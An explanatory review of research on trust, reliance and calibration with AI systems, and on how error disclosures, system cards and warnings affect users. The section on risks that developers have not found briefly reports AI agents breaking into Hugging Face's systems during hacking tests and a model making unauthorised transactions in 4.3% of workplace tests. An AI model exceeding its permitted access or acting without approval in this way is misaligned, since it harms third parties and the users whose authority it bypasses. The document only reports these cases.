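# How disclosure and training affect trust in AI systems and reliance on them

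## What are trust, reliance and calibration, and how are they measured?

Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, examines both trust in AI systems and reliance on them. Trust is the attitude of expecting a system to help one reach a goal in an uncertain situation. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice or leaving a task to it. The everyday phrase "trusting AI" covers both, but anyone studying the effects of training or disclosure (telling users that a system errs, and where) has to distinguish them, because a warning can change what users know about a system, and even what they say about it, without changing how they use it.

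The vocabulary comes from research on autopilots, alarms and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three problems with how people use automation. Misuse is over-reliance, where operators leave too much to the machine and monitor it badly. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. If designers set an alarm to catch nearly every instance of an event but overlook how rare the event is, most of its alerts are false and operators learn to ignore it. Abuse is the automation of a job by designers and managers without regard for what remains for the person to do. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), produced as part of work for the US Army, also started from misuse and disuse.

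Lee and See (2004) give examples of both failures in *Trust in automation*, a review that studies of AI still cite for its definitions. After the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Lee and See described trust as one step in a sequence. Beliefs about a system (for example, that it was right yesterday or that a colleague recommends it) shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the act. An operator who trusts the automation may still not rely on it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See concluded that trust "guides, but does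 not completely determine, reliance".

Calibration is the match between a user's trust and how well the system performs in the case at hand. Trusting a system more than its capability warrants can lead to misuse, and trusting it less can lead to disuse. Lee and See added two other properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. A user with poor resolution trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one almost equally. Specificity is how far trust is tied to a particular function or moment instead of the whole product. A driver might be right to trust a lane-keeping system on a dry motorway and distrust it in roadworks, so one general level of trust would be wrong in both places even if it were correct on average.

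Appropriate reliance, the behavioural counterpart of calibrated trust, means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own checking. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), name the two kinds of error it produces. A radiologist makes a commission error when she acts on a wrong output, such as by reporting a tumour because the software marked a harmless shadow. She makes an omission error when she misses a real tumour because the software marked nothing.

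In algorithm aversion, by contrast, people reject a system's advice even though it is better than the alternative. In a 2015 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". Some later studies count every rejection of correct advice as aversion, which seems too broad. A doctor who overrules a system's correct diagnosis may have had sound reasons for doing so, and a single rejection is not enough to tell whether she avoids good systems in general.

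### The answer, advice, answer experiment

To measure reliance, researchers need cases with a known right answer and participants who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. For example, a participant judges whether a photograph is real or AI-generated, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again, keeping or changing the first answer. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor design, with the human as the judge. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour, and 20 of them used this sequence or a longer version of it.

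The first answer matters because a participant whose final answer matches the advice may have followed it or may have already reached the same answer alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore assume that the researcher has the user's own prediction for each case. The researcher can then also calculate how well an ideal combination of human and AI would have done, and compare real users against it.

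Researchers can collect people's first answers in a separate session before showing them any advice. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify 216 images alone, then classify the same images with advice in a later session. The advice came from a simulated AI. Simulating the system is common (7 of the 22 studies in the review did so) and lets the experimenter decide how often the advice is wrong.

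Each piece of advice can end in one of four ways:

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate override |

The two error rates follow directly from the table:

over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

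Participants in Peters and Scharlau's study accepted 45.2% of the wrong advice (over-reliance) and rejected 14.5% of the right advice (under-reliance).

A serious weakness of these rates is that they include cases where the user and the system agreed from the start. Suppose a participant never looks at the advice and is right 75% of the time on a two-choice task. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she will appear to follow 75% of the right advice and only 25% of the wrong advice, which suggests she relies on the AI fairly well when she doesn't rely on it at all.

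Stricter measures keep only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. Where the two coincide, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, a researcher cannot infer reliance at all. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, write out the two ratios that many studies now report:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ (switches to right advice + refusals of right advice)

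relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ (refusals of wrong advice + switches to wrong advice)

Relative AI reliance is measured on cases where the user was initially wrong and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance on cases where the user was initially right and the AI was wrong. A perfect user would score 1 on both.

How readily people appear to follow advice can depend on which cases are counted. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements on skin cancer, deepfakes, colonoscopy videos, hotel reviews and other material. They counted only cases where people and the AI disagreed, and found that people switched to right advice 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 80% of the time. These figures make people look stubborn, whereas Peters and Scharlau's acceptance rates, which cover all cases, make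 them look pliable. Different tasks and participants account for some of the gap. In several of the ten datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to estimate switching from the difference between groups. Even so, comparing reliance figures across studies requires checking which cases each study counted.

The design also has limitations. Advice usually appears on every trial, so the experiment detects commission errors but rarely omission errors, which require the system to stay silent. It also assumes that answers are clearly right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis point out that generative AI output often has no fixed correct answer to score it against, and that 20 of their 22 studies tested novices, many of them crowd workers doing tasks they had no expertise or stake in.

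### Why ratings of trust cannot replace behaviour

Asking people how much they trust a system is much easier than measuring how they rely on it. A trust questionnaire asks how much they agree with a series of statements about the system, or at its simplest asks one question. Peters and Scharlau, for example, asked participants to rate how much they trusted the AI's advice on a scale from 1 to 7. Such ratings measure trust as an attitude, but they cannot replace measures of reliance, partly because other factors intervene between the two in Lee and See's chain. Raees and Papangelis describe mismatches in both directions. One user may rate a system highly because it keeps agreeing with her, even when her answers are wrong, while another may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway.

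A more basic problem is that a single general rating can't measure appropriate reliance, which is a pattern across cases. Two users could both rate a system 5 out of 7, even though one follows all of its advice and the other follows nearly all of the correct advice and almost none of the incorrect advice.

Questionnaire ratings can even predict the opposite of how people behave. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire meant to identify people prone to complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored as more prone to complacency caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Screening out high scorers would have removed the better monitors in that condition. This is one condition of one experiment, so it doesn't show that complacent people are vigilant, but it is a reason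 to be cautious about inferring behaviour from questionnaires.

Asking people to rate their trust in each case separately comes closer to measuring calibration, since the researcher can compare each rating with the system's actual performance. But in Ventura and colleagues' skin-lesion study, lay participants could hardly separate their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy.

Behavioural measures can also give different results from one another, so a study that records only how often people agree with an AI can miss changes in how much they check its answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions together with a language model's answers, and varied how they displayed the model's uncertainty. Participants agreed with the AI more often when the researchers marked uncertainty on single words. Marking it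 on steps of the reasoning did not increase agreement, but participants did fewer web searches, opened fewer of the links provided and became less confident in their own answers.

An observer also cannot infer trust from behaviour. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 368,644 replies from real chatbot conversations, each responding to a claim or recommendation that the user could have questioned. Users checked or challenged the claim or recommendation in 28.7% of these replies. In the rest, the user may have believed the chatbot or may have looked the matter up elsewhere before replying, and chat logs do not record which.

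### Discrimination and threshold

When over-reliance falls, under-reliance tends to rise, because a user who grows warier follows less wrong advice and, very often, less right advice too. Researchers use signal detection theory, a statistical account of how observers tell signals from noise, to test whether a warning or a course has made users better at telling right advice from wrong or only warier.

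The idea is easiest to picture. Every piece of advice leaves the user with some impression of how credible it is. Right advice leaves a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so a plot of them gives two overlapping bell curves, one for right advice and one for wrong. Discrimination is how well the user tells the system's right outputs from its wrong ones, and its measure is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, written d′ ("d-prime"). At a d′ of zero the curves coincide and the user is guessing. The threshold is how readily the user follows the system at all, whether it is right or wrong: the point on the scale of credibility above which the user goes along with the advice. Berger and colleagues, who call the threshold "response bias" and write it c, compute both from the same two shares:

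d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice followed) + z(share of wrong advice followed)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The value of c is negative for users who tend to follow advice and positive for those who tend to reject it. On average across the ten datasets, users followed 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which means the users were poor at telling right advice from wrong and tended to reject both.

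Like the simpler rates, d′ depends on which cases are included. Berger and colleagues use only disagreements. When d′ is calculated over all cases, it also reflects the user's own skill at the task, so the imaginary participant who ignores the advice and is right three times in four would have a d′ of 1.35. Adding up correct answers does require all the cases, and the example below counts them all.

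### A worked example

Suppose an AI advises on 100 two-choice cases and is right in 80 of them. Because there are only two choices, a user who rejects wrong advice gives the right answer. Before any warning, the user follows 95% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. She gets 76 answers right by following advice and 6 by rejecting it, for a total of 82. Her d′ is z(95%) − z(70%) = 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12.

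Now she reads a blunt warning that the system makes mistakes. The warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong. If it moves only her threshold, so that she now follows half of the wrong advice, she must also follow less of the right advice, about 87%, because her d′ is still 1.12. The errors she follows drop from 14 to 10, but the right answers she rejects rise from 4 to about 10.5. Her total falls to about 79.5, slightly below the 80 she would get by copying the AI every time.

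Suppose instead that a cue helps her see which particular answers are doubtful. She still follows 95% of the right advice but only 40% of the wrong advice, so she gets 76 + 12 = 88 cases right.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | Followed errors | Rejected right answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 95% | 70% | 1.12 | 14 | 4 | 82 |
| Blunt warning | 87% | 50% | 1.12 | 10 | 10.5 | 79.5 |
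| Cue that improves discrimination | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | 8 | 4 | 88 |

A blunt warning could not have raised this user's score much. She started with 82 correct answers, and the best possible threshold yields about 82.1 for someone with a d′ of 1.12 using an AI that is right 80% of the time.

But the number of correct answers is the right measure only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the best threshold maximises the expected payoff, and that payoffs differ between tasks. With the blunt warning, the user followed 4 fewer wrong answers but rejected about 6.5 more right ones. The warning therefore helps whenever following a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (6.5 ÷ 4). In a quiz the ratio is 1, so the warning lowers her score. If following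 a wrong answer can poison a patient, while rejecting a right one delays a prescription, the ratio may be far above 1.6, and the warning would then make her decisions safer despite lowering her score.

Real tasks differ in whether users lack discrimination or have set their threshold badly. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes. Alone they were right 51% of the time, about chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have been much more accurate if they had followed more of the advice, and a warning that made them warier would have moved their threshold in the wrong direction. In another dataset, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative. Alone they were right 88% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. Their threshold was already close to neutral, so to improve they needed better discrimination.

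A real warning may move the threshold very little. Peters and Scharlau told all their participants that the AI was good at the task but might sometimes err. They also told one randomly chosen group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The cautioned group accepted 76.8% of all advice, and the other group accepted 77.8%. The cautioned group benefited slightly less from right advice. It accepted wrong advice about as often as the other group, and any protection it gained was too small to distinguish from zero, whereas the invented user cut the number of errors she followed by more than a quarter.

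## What does a well-informed user of an AI system know?

Participants in Peters and Scharlau's experiment learned little more from the caution than that the AI might err. Many users of chatbots know about as much as that. A well-informed user would know:

- that the system makes errors
- how often it makes them
- in which conditions errors are more likely
- what an error looks like
- what an error would cost, and who would bear the cost
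- how to check an answer
- what remains the user's own duty

Suppose a man with a sore back asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen he can take in a day. He also takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, but he doesn't mention it because he sees no connection. The chatbot gives him the standard adult dose. He has read the notice on the screen and accepts that chatbots make mistakes, but he doesn't know how often they get questions about medicines wrong, or that leaving out his other tablets makes a wrong answer more likely. He expects a mistake to look odd, but this answer is fluent and would be correct for most adults. He doesn't know that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, or that a pharmacist could answer his question in a minute. He also assumes the chatbot would have asked about other medicines if they mattered, and doesn't realize that he needed to mention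 them himself.

Knowing when errors are more likely would have helped him more than knowing an overall error rate. In 2025 The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 model, since replaced by newer ones, gave incorrect responses about 10% of the time, but a single figure for all kinds of questions was little guide to its accuracy about ibuprofen. In *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly*, OpenAI warns that made-up answers are more likely when a question is ambiguous, when the details are very complex or specific, or when the answer depends on recent information. The ibuprofen question was ambiguous because the safe dose depended on facts he had left out.

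Sometimes the condition under which a system fails is narrow enough for users to act on directly. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, a health assistant that OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds*, the assistant mostly failed to tell people clearly to go to the emergency room in emergencies. Someone who knows this won't use it to decide whether chest pain needs emergency care.

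Users seem to know that they should check a chatbot's responses better than they know how to check them. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 people in the US and UK, found that 89.5% felt that they, not the chatbot, were responsible for checking. Yet 42.4% of users said they felt uncertain because they couldn't tell whether a response was accurate, and 35.5% rarely or never checked responses that sounded confident. F-Secure sells security products and stands to benefit from users' worries, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

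### How developers inform people

The most common form of disclosure is the short notice on the chat screen. Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* gives ChatGPT's wording as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." This notice reaches nearly every user, but it conveys only that errors happen and that checking is the user's job. An earlier version warned of inaccurate information "about people, places, or facts". Willison, in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, called that version clearly inadequate in 2023, after a lawyer had submitted invented cases to a court. He objected that users could not have guessed from the notice that ChatGPT would also defend a false claim by inventing further details.

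Some chatbots also put warnings inside their answers to medical questions, where the man with the sore back would have been more likely to notice them, but such warnings had become rare by 2025. Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford and her colleagues put 500 health questions to successive generations of models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* reports that only about 1% of the outputs in 2025 included a statement that the chatbot was not qualified to give medical guidance. Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* reports that the published study found a significant decline in disclaimers from 2022 to 2025. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so the answers may have been more cautious than the 1% suggests.

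Instructions for use come closest to covering the whole list. The EU's AI Act requires them for high-risk systems, including many medical ones. *Transparency in healthcare AI* (Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues, 2026) condenses the required contents into 12 sections, which include the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, its performance with particular groups of people, risks to health, proper usage and human control. The instructions are meant for "deployers", such as hospitals and their staff, so someone using a general chatbot at home would probably never see them. Public documentation can be much less complete. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products on sale in Europe against 55 questions. The median product earned 29.1% of the available points, and the documentation often omitted limits on where and for whom to use the product.

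A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) credits the idea to Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed in 2019 that every card report the model's intended use, performance measures and ethical considerations. The readers are often developers choosing a component for their own software. Puhlfürß (2025) studied guidelines and ten cards for *Model Cards Revisited* and concluded that developers mostly describe capabilities and reliability and neglect matters like explainability and the user's autonomy. There is a commercial reason for such gaps. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Life Gives You AI* that providers generally gain by revealing favourable facts and hiding unfavourable ones.

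System cards are longer reports that developers publish with a new model, and they are supposed to cover both the model and the product around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that most of them concentrated on the model, and that few recorded failures and fixes after release. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows why such records are useful. OpenAI corrected the model's health scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the tests, so anyone who read the card before then saw the wrong scores.

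Even with the right numbers, the man with the sore back could not tell how often the chatbot errs. GPT-6 Astra scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, but the score measures how well the answers meet grading criteria, adjusted for length, not the percentage that are correct. OpenAI tested the model for hallucinations (fluent but false statements) on conversations in which users had already flagged an error. It says these cases are unusually error-prone and warns against reading the results as error rates in everyday use. The seven points at the start of the system card cover matters such as hacking ability, resistance to manipulation and the monitoring of the model, but not wrong answers to ordinary factual questions.

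OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* is a plainer source for consumers, but they have to find it themselves. The table compares the page with the chat notice and with the parts of the system card most relevant to a question about medicines.

| What a user may know | Chat notice | OpenAI help page | OpenAI system card: health and hallucination sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the system errs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
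| How often | No | No | Test scores, but no rate for everyday use |
| In which conditions | No | Partly: recent events, inaccessible websites, disputed questions | Partly: lower scores on a harder set of health questions |
| What an error looks like | No | Yes: invented citations, a confident tone, oversimplification | No |
| What it would cost, and whom | No | No | No |
| How to check | No | Yes: open the links, verify quotes and data | No |
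| The user's own duty | To check | To check, and to treat answers as a first draft | No |

Onboarding screens reach the actual user at a useful moment, just before they first use a system. Ventura and colleagues wrote five versions for their skin-lesion classifier. One had no examples, and the others showed two confident predictions, two unconfident ones or one of each. The fullest version also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion. A user who sees this learns a specific condition in which the system fails and what the failure looks like.

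Courses and teaching pages can cover the whole list, but they reach only people who seek them out or whose employer or school provides them. They are also a good place to explain duties that depend on the setting. For example, in its tips on responsible use, OpenAI tells people who use ChatGPT at work that their company's rules come first.

### From publication to use

A published fact is of no use until someone sees it, reads it, understands it, recalls it at the right moment and applies it to the case at hand. At each step some people drop out, and the losses multiply. Suppose that 60% of users see a notice, 50% of those read it, 60% of the readers understand it, and 50% of those who understood it recall it when they need it:

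0.60 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.09

Only 9% of users could then apply the fact, and some of them wouldn't. The rates are invented, but they illustrate why improving one step may achieve less than its designers hope. If the developer rewrote the notice so that every reader understood it, the figure would rise only to 15%. If the notice appeared when users needed it, so that nobody had to recall anything, the figure would reach 18%.

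Few studies measure the real rates, and even the number of people who read system cards is hard to establish. The nearest evidence concerns privacy policies and terms of service. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen's *From Awareness to Practice* surveyed 267 American chatbot users, who rated their agreement that they reviewed these texts at an average of 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers recruited through social media and friends, and most participants were young graduates, so the figure may not hold for the wider public. People may also overstate how much they read. Ordinary users probably don't read system cards any more often, given their length. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts 6 pages of assessment in Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and more than 200 pages in its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

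Specialists have more reason to read a model's documentation. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) describes an experiment on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The researchers added detailed documentation cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. Some people choosing a model may therefore look at the card, though downloads don't show what they read or understood. Clinicians are in a worse position. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* reports that they lack training, time and relevant information from manufacturers.

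Readers also have to find the right passage. Spagnolli and colleagues showed 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers the section titles of a simplified set of instructions for use, and asked each of them where the answers to two questions would be. For 15 of the study's 24 questions, no section drew more than half of the responses. One of these questions was whether there are patients for whom the device is not recommended, which someone on warfarin would need to know. The most popular section for that question drew 44% of responses. Participants could also mark words they found obscure, and 203 of them marked "resilience", which appeared in the title of the section on accuracy. The study did not test whether people understood the sections.

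To apply a fact, a user has to recognise that it fits the present case. The man with the sore back might remember that chatbots do badly with ambiguous questions and still not notice that his own question is ambiguous. People can also fail to use information that they can plainly see. In a simulated market run by Erlei and colleagues, some participants could see the quality of every AI system on offer, yet they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

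### Testing what users know

Researchers can ask people how much they know about AI or test them on it. Ventura and colleagues tested people with five four-option multiple-choice questions. The median score was 4 out of 5, so the test could barely separate good knowledge from excellent knowledge. Its reliability was 0.38, when researchers usually want at least 0.7, which means that well over half of the variation in scores was noise rather than lasting differences between people. If scores on such a test fail to predict who uses an AI system well, the reason may be that the test measures knowledge poorly.

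The same study included a separate quiz on the ABCDE rule, a checklist for spotting suspicious moles. Users need this knowledge of skin, rather than knowledge of AI, to check the classifier's output. Someone could do well on the AI questions and still be unable to tell that a particular prediction is wrong. For the ibuprofen case, a fairer test would be to show people several chatbot answers about medicines and ask which they would check, where, and what could happen if each were wrong.

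Evidence on whether people judge their own understanding well is less direct. In the survey by Gumusel and colleagues, 46% were very or extremely confident in using chatbots, but when asked whether they felt well informed about how chatbots handle data, their average agreement was only 2.30 out of 5. People can evidently feel competent with a tool while admitting they know little about one aspect of it. In the study of instructions for use, participants were on average more confident on questions where they agreed more, which suggests some awareness of when they were guessing. However, they could have agreed on wrong answers, and neither study compared what people thought they knew with their score on a test.

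### Risks that the developer does not know

A developer can't disclose a risk it hasn't discovered, and testing reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If a developer runs 300 independent tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, since a standard rule puts the upper limit at 95% confidence at 3 divided by the number of tests. That limit applies only to cases like the ones tested. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". One test in the card checks whether the model, when stuck on a very hard hacking exercise, will attack computers outside the exercise. OpenAI devised this test only after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

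The objection is strong against any promise to tell users how often, under what conditions and in what form a system errs, though a developer can at least state what it has and hasn't tested. The objection is weaker against the rest of the list. The danger of combining ibuprofen with warfarin comes from the drugs, and a pharmacist will catch the problem whether or not OpenAI has tested its model on it. Checking protects users less when a system acts on their behalf, because the harm may come before they can check anything. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tests, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%, even with instructions about when to ask the user for approval.

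## Does telling users about a system's limits change how they rely on it?

Error rates, disclaimers and lists of known weaknesses are general disclosures, which describe the system as a whole. If a developer publishes an accurate error rate where users will read it, it can help them decide how readily to follow the system. A general disclosure can help users identify wrong answers only if it specifies a condition that they can recognise in the case in front of them.

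### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

A user who learns a system's accuracy has reason to move her threshold, and signal detection theory gives the size of the move. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the best threshold is

c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

where p is the system's accuracy and ln is the natural logarithm. Take a user with a d′ of 1.12, like the invented user who read a blunt warning. With a system that is right 80% of the time, she does best by following about 96% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong. With a system that is right only 60% of the time, she should follow about 82% and 42%. If she treated the weaker system like the stronger one, she would get about 68 cases in 100 right instead of 72. The true figure is therefore worth four or five right answers to her, although it does nothing for her discrimination.

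In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), published before chatbots were in common use, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach told lay participants how accurate a model was and then let them see how well it performed. They measured participants' reported trust in the model and how often participants changed their own predictions to match it. Stated and observed accuracy both affected these measures, and the effect of the stated figure depended on what participants went on to observe. A change in how often people switch suggests that they have become more or less willing to follow the model, but it doesn't show whether they have got better at accepting its right predictions and rejecting its wrong ones. Ventura and colleagues, surveying later experiments, write that observed accuracy often outweighs stated accuracy, although early impressions can persist.

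In some settings, users learn little from experience about how common unreliable AI systems are. Erlei and colleagues had 330 participants make 30 two-choice decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, with a payment for each right answer. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they learned afterwards whether the answer was right. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. Participants who saw only the systems' names overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates did not improve significantly with experience.

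Other participants could see an accuracy label for each system. A low figure always meant a bad system, but a third of the bad systems had high figures because they did well on tests and then failed on new cases. No sellers took part, so nobody could hide an unfavourable label. The experiment therefore resembles a rule requiring every provider to publish the same accuracy measure, rather than a market in which providers choose what to reveal.

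| Bad systems out of ten | Delegated decisions that went to bad systems, no label | The same, with accuracy label | Extra right answers per ten decisions with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The labels changed which systems people delegated decisions to, but did not significantly change how many decisions they delegated. Across the conditions with and without labels, participants delegated about 60% of their decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were.

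In the middle market, participants delegated no more often with the labels than without them, although the labels should have made them more willing to. A system picked at random there was right 45% of the time, worse than the roughly 55% that the researchers expected people to achieve alone. A system picked from those with a high label was right 65% of the time. In the worst market, the labels could not help much because three of the four systems with a high label were bad.

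Another group of 30 participants faced nine bad systems and one good one, but could see both the accuracy of each system and the quality of its training data, which was enough to identify the good one with certainty. They got about three more answers right in every ten than people who had no information. They still made 42% of the decisions themselves, which lowered their score by an average of about five right answers out of 30.

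Accuracy labels thus helped participants tell good systems from bad ones but did not change their threshold for delegating. The experiment cannot show whether labels help people tell one system's right answers from its wrong ones, because participants delegated before they saw any answer. The bad systems were also far less accurate than a coin toss, so avoiding them helped more than it would among ordinary products.

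### Lists of limitations

A patient whose hospital has bought one system, or an employee whose company provides one chatbot, cannot choose between systems. These users need to know when the system they have is likely to fail.

Ventura and colleagues tested whether describing a system's weaknesses to users would help. In October 2025 they recruited 418 people in the UK, matched to the population by sex, age and region, and showed each of them 15 predictions about skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the system's training data, and a map of the areas that influenced the result. For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy on scales from 0 to 100. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best earned a bonus.

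Participants had first gone through one of the five introductions. The limitations group saw the fullest one, which included a confident prediction, an unconfident prediction and the warning about rotated, blurred or brightened photographs. The researchers then measured calibration as the distance between a participant's ratings and six benchmarks of the system's performance, including its overall accuracy and its accuracy on the 15 cases the participant saw.

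The group told about the system's limitations mostly understood that it was fragile, scoring 3.99 out of 5 on a check of this, against 3.40 for the other groups. The message had much less effect on trust. On a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole, the differences between introductions disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's initial trust in AI. When people rated their trust case by case, the limitations group differed reliably only from the group that saw no examples, and it trusted the system's predictions slightly more (73 against 67). The fuller introduction may have made the system seem better understood, but the study did not test this explanation.

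Those higher ratings were better calibrated on only some benchmarks. The two groups' calibration differed significantly on three of the six benchmarks for trust and on four of the six for estimated accuracy. The result is also weak evidence about the effect of describing limitations, because one group saw both two examples and a description of limitations, while the other saw neither. The fairest test of the description is a comparison with the group that saw the same mix of examples without it, and the trust ratings of those two groups did not differ significantly.

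One reason may be that participants could not apply the warning. They looked at a fixed image and could not rotate or brighten it to check whether the prediction would change. The same disclosure might be much more useful to someone using a phone app at home, who could take a second photograph in different light.

The calibration of participants' case-by-case trust depended more on which 15 cases they saw than on how the system was introduced. The researchers had sorted the cases into five sets that differed in how often the system was right. The sets explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, and the introductions explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that people picked up on the quality of the predictions, but part of the difference may come from how calibration is calculated. If two people both give an average rating of 70, and the system was right on 70% of one person's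 cases and 50% of the other's, their calibration errors are 0 and 20, even though they judged in the same way. The sets explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which suggests that people noticed less than the 31% implies. Participants never learned whether a prediction was correct, so it is unsurprising that their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

Participants in this study gave ratings and never had to decide whether to follow a prediction, so the data cannot show whether the introductions changed how willing people were to rely on the system overall or made them better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

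The evidence is more encouraging for disclosures that users can match to the case at hand. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people respond to false statements by AI, describes an experiment in which Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail. Across three kinds of task, this information improved both error detection and appropriate reliance, which suggests that people became better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, not just more wary. Blanchard and colleagues call such targeted information promising but note that few studies have tested it.

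### Instructions to be careful

In an experiment with 216 images, Peters and Scharlau gave the cautioned group more help than most disclosures do, such as the notice on a chatbot's screen. They advised these participants to stay cautious and told them that some errors would be obvious to a human and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest. The simulated AI's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered, so participants had plenty of errors to catch.

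Peters and Scharlau concluded that the cautionary instruction worsened performance. Advice improved the cautioned group's classification of the images by 0.85 d′ and the other group's by 0.89. Here d′ measures how well people sorted the images, not how well they told right advice from wrong. The margins of uncertainty overlap, so the safer conclusion is that the instruction failed to help. The researchers ran the experiment four times, with abstract shapes and with real and fake pictures, each in a laboratory and online. Only the laboratory version with shapes showed the expected benefit. The clearest sign of harm was that the cautioned group gained less from right advice.

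The acceptance rates that Peters and Scharlau report make it possible to work out discrimination and threshold directly:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ (right advice against wrong) | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautioned group | 85.1% | 44.2% | 1.19 | −0.45 |
| Other group | 85.9% | 46.0% | 1.17 | −0.49 |

These values are based on every trial, so they partly reflect participants' own skill at the task. Telling participants to trust their intuition did not improve it. Discrimination was practically identical in the two groups, and the threshold shifted very slightly towards caution.

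Tests of real chatbot disclaimers give mixed results. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT to reason about diagnoses. Students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice no differently from those who saw no warning. This is evidence against a large shift in the students' threshold for accepting advice. It provides little evidence about whether the warning helped them tell right advice from wrong, which would require separate figures for each.

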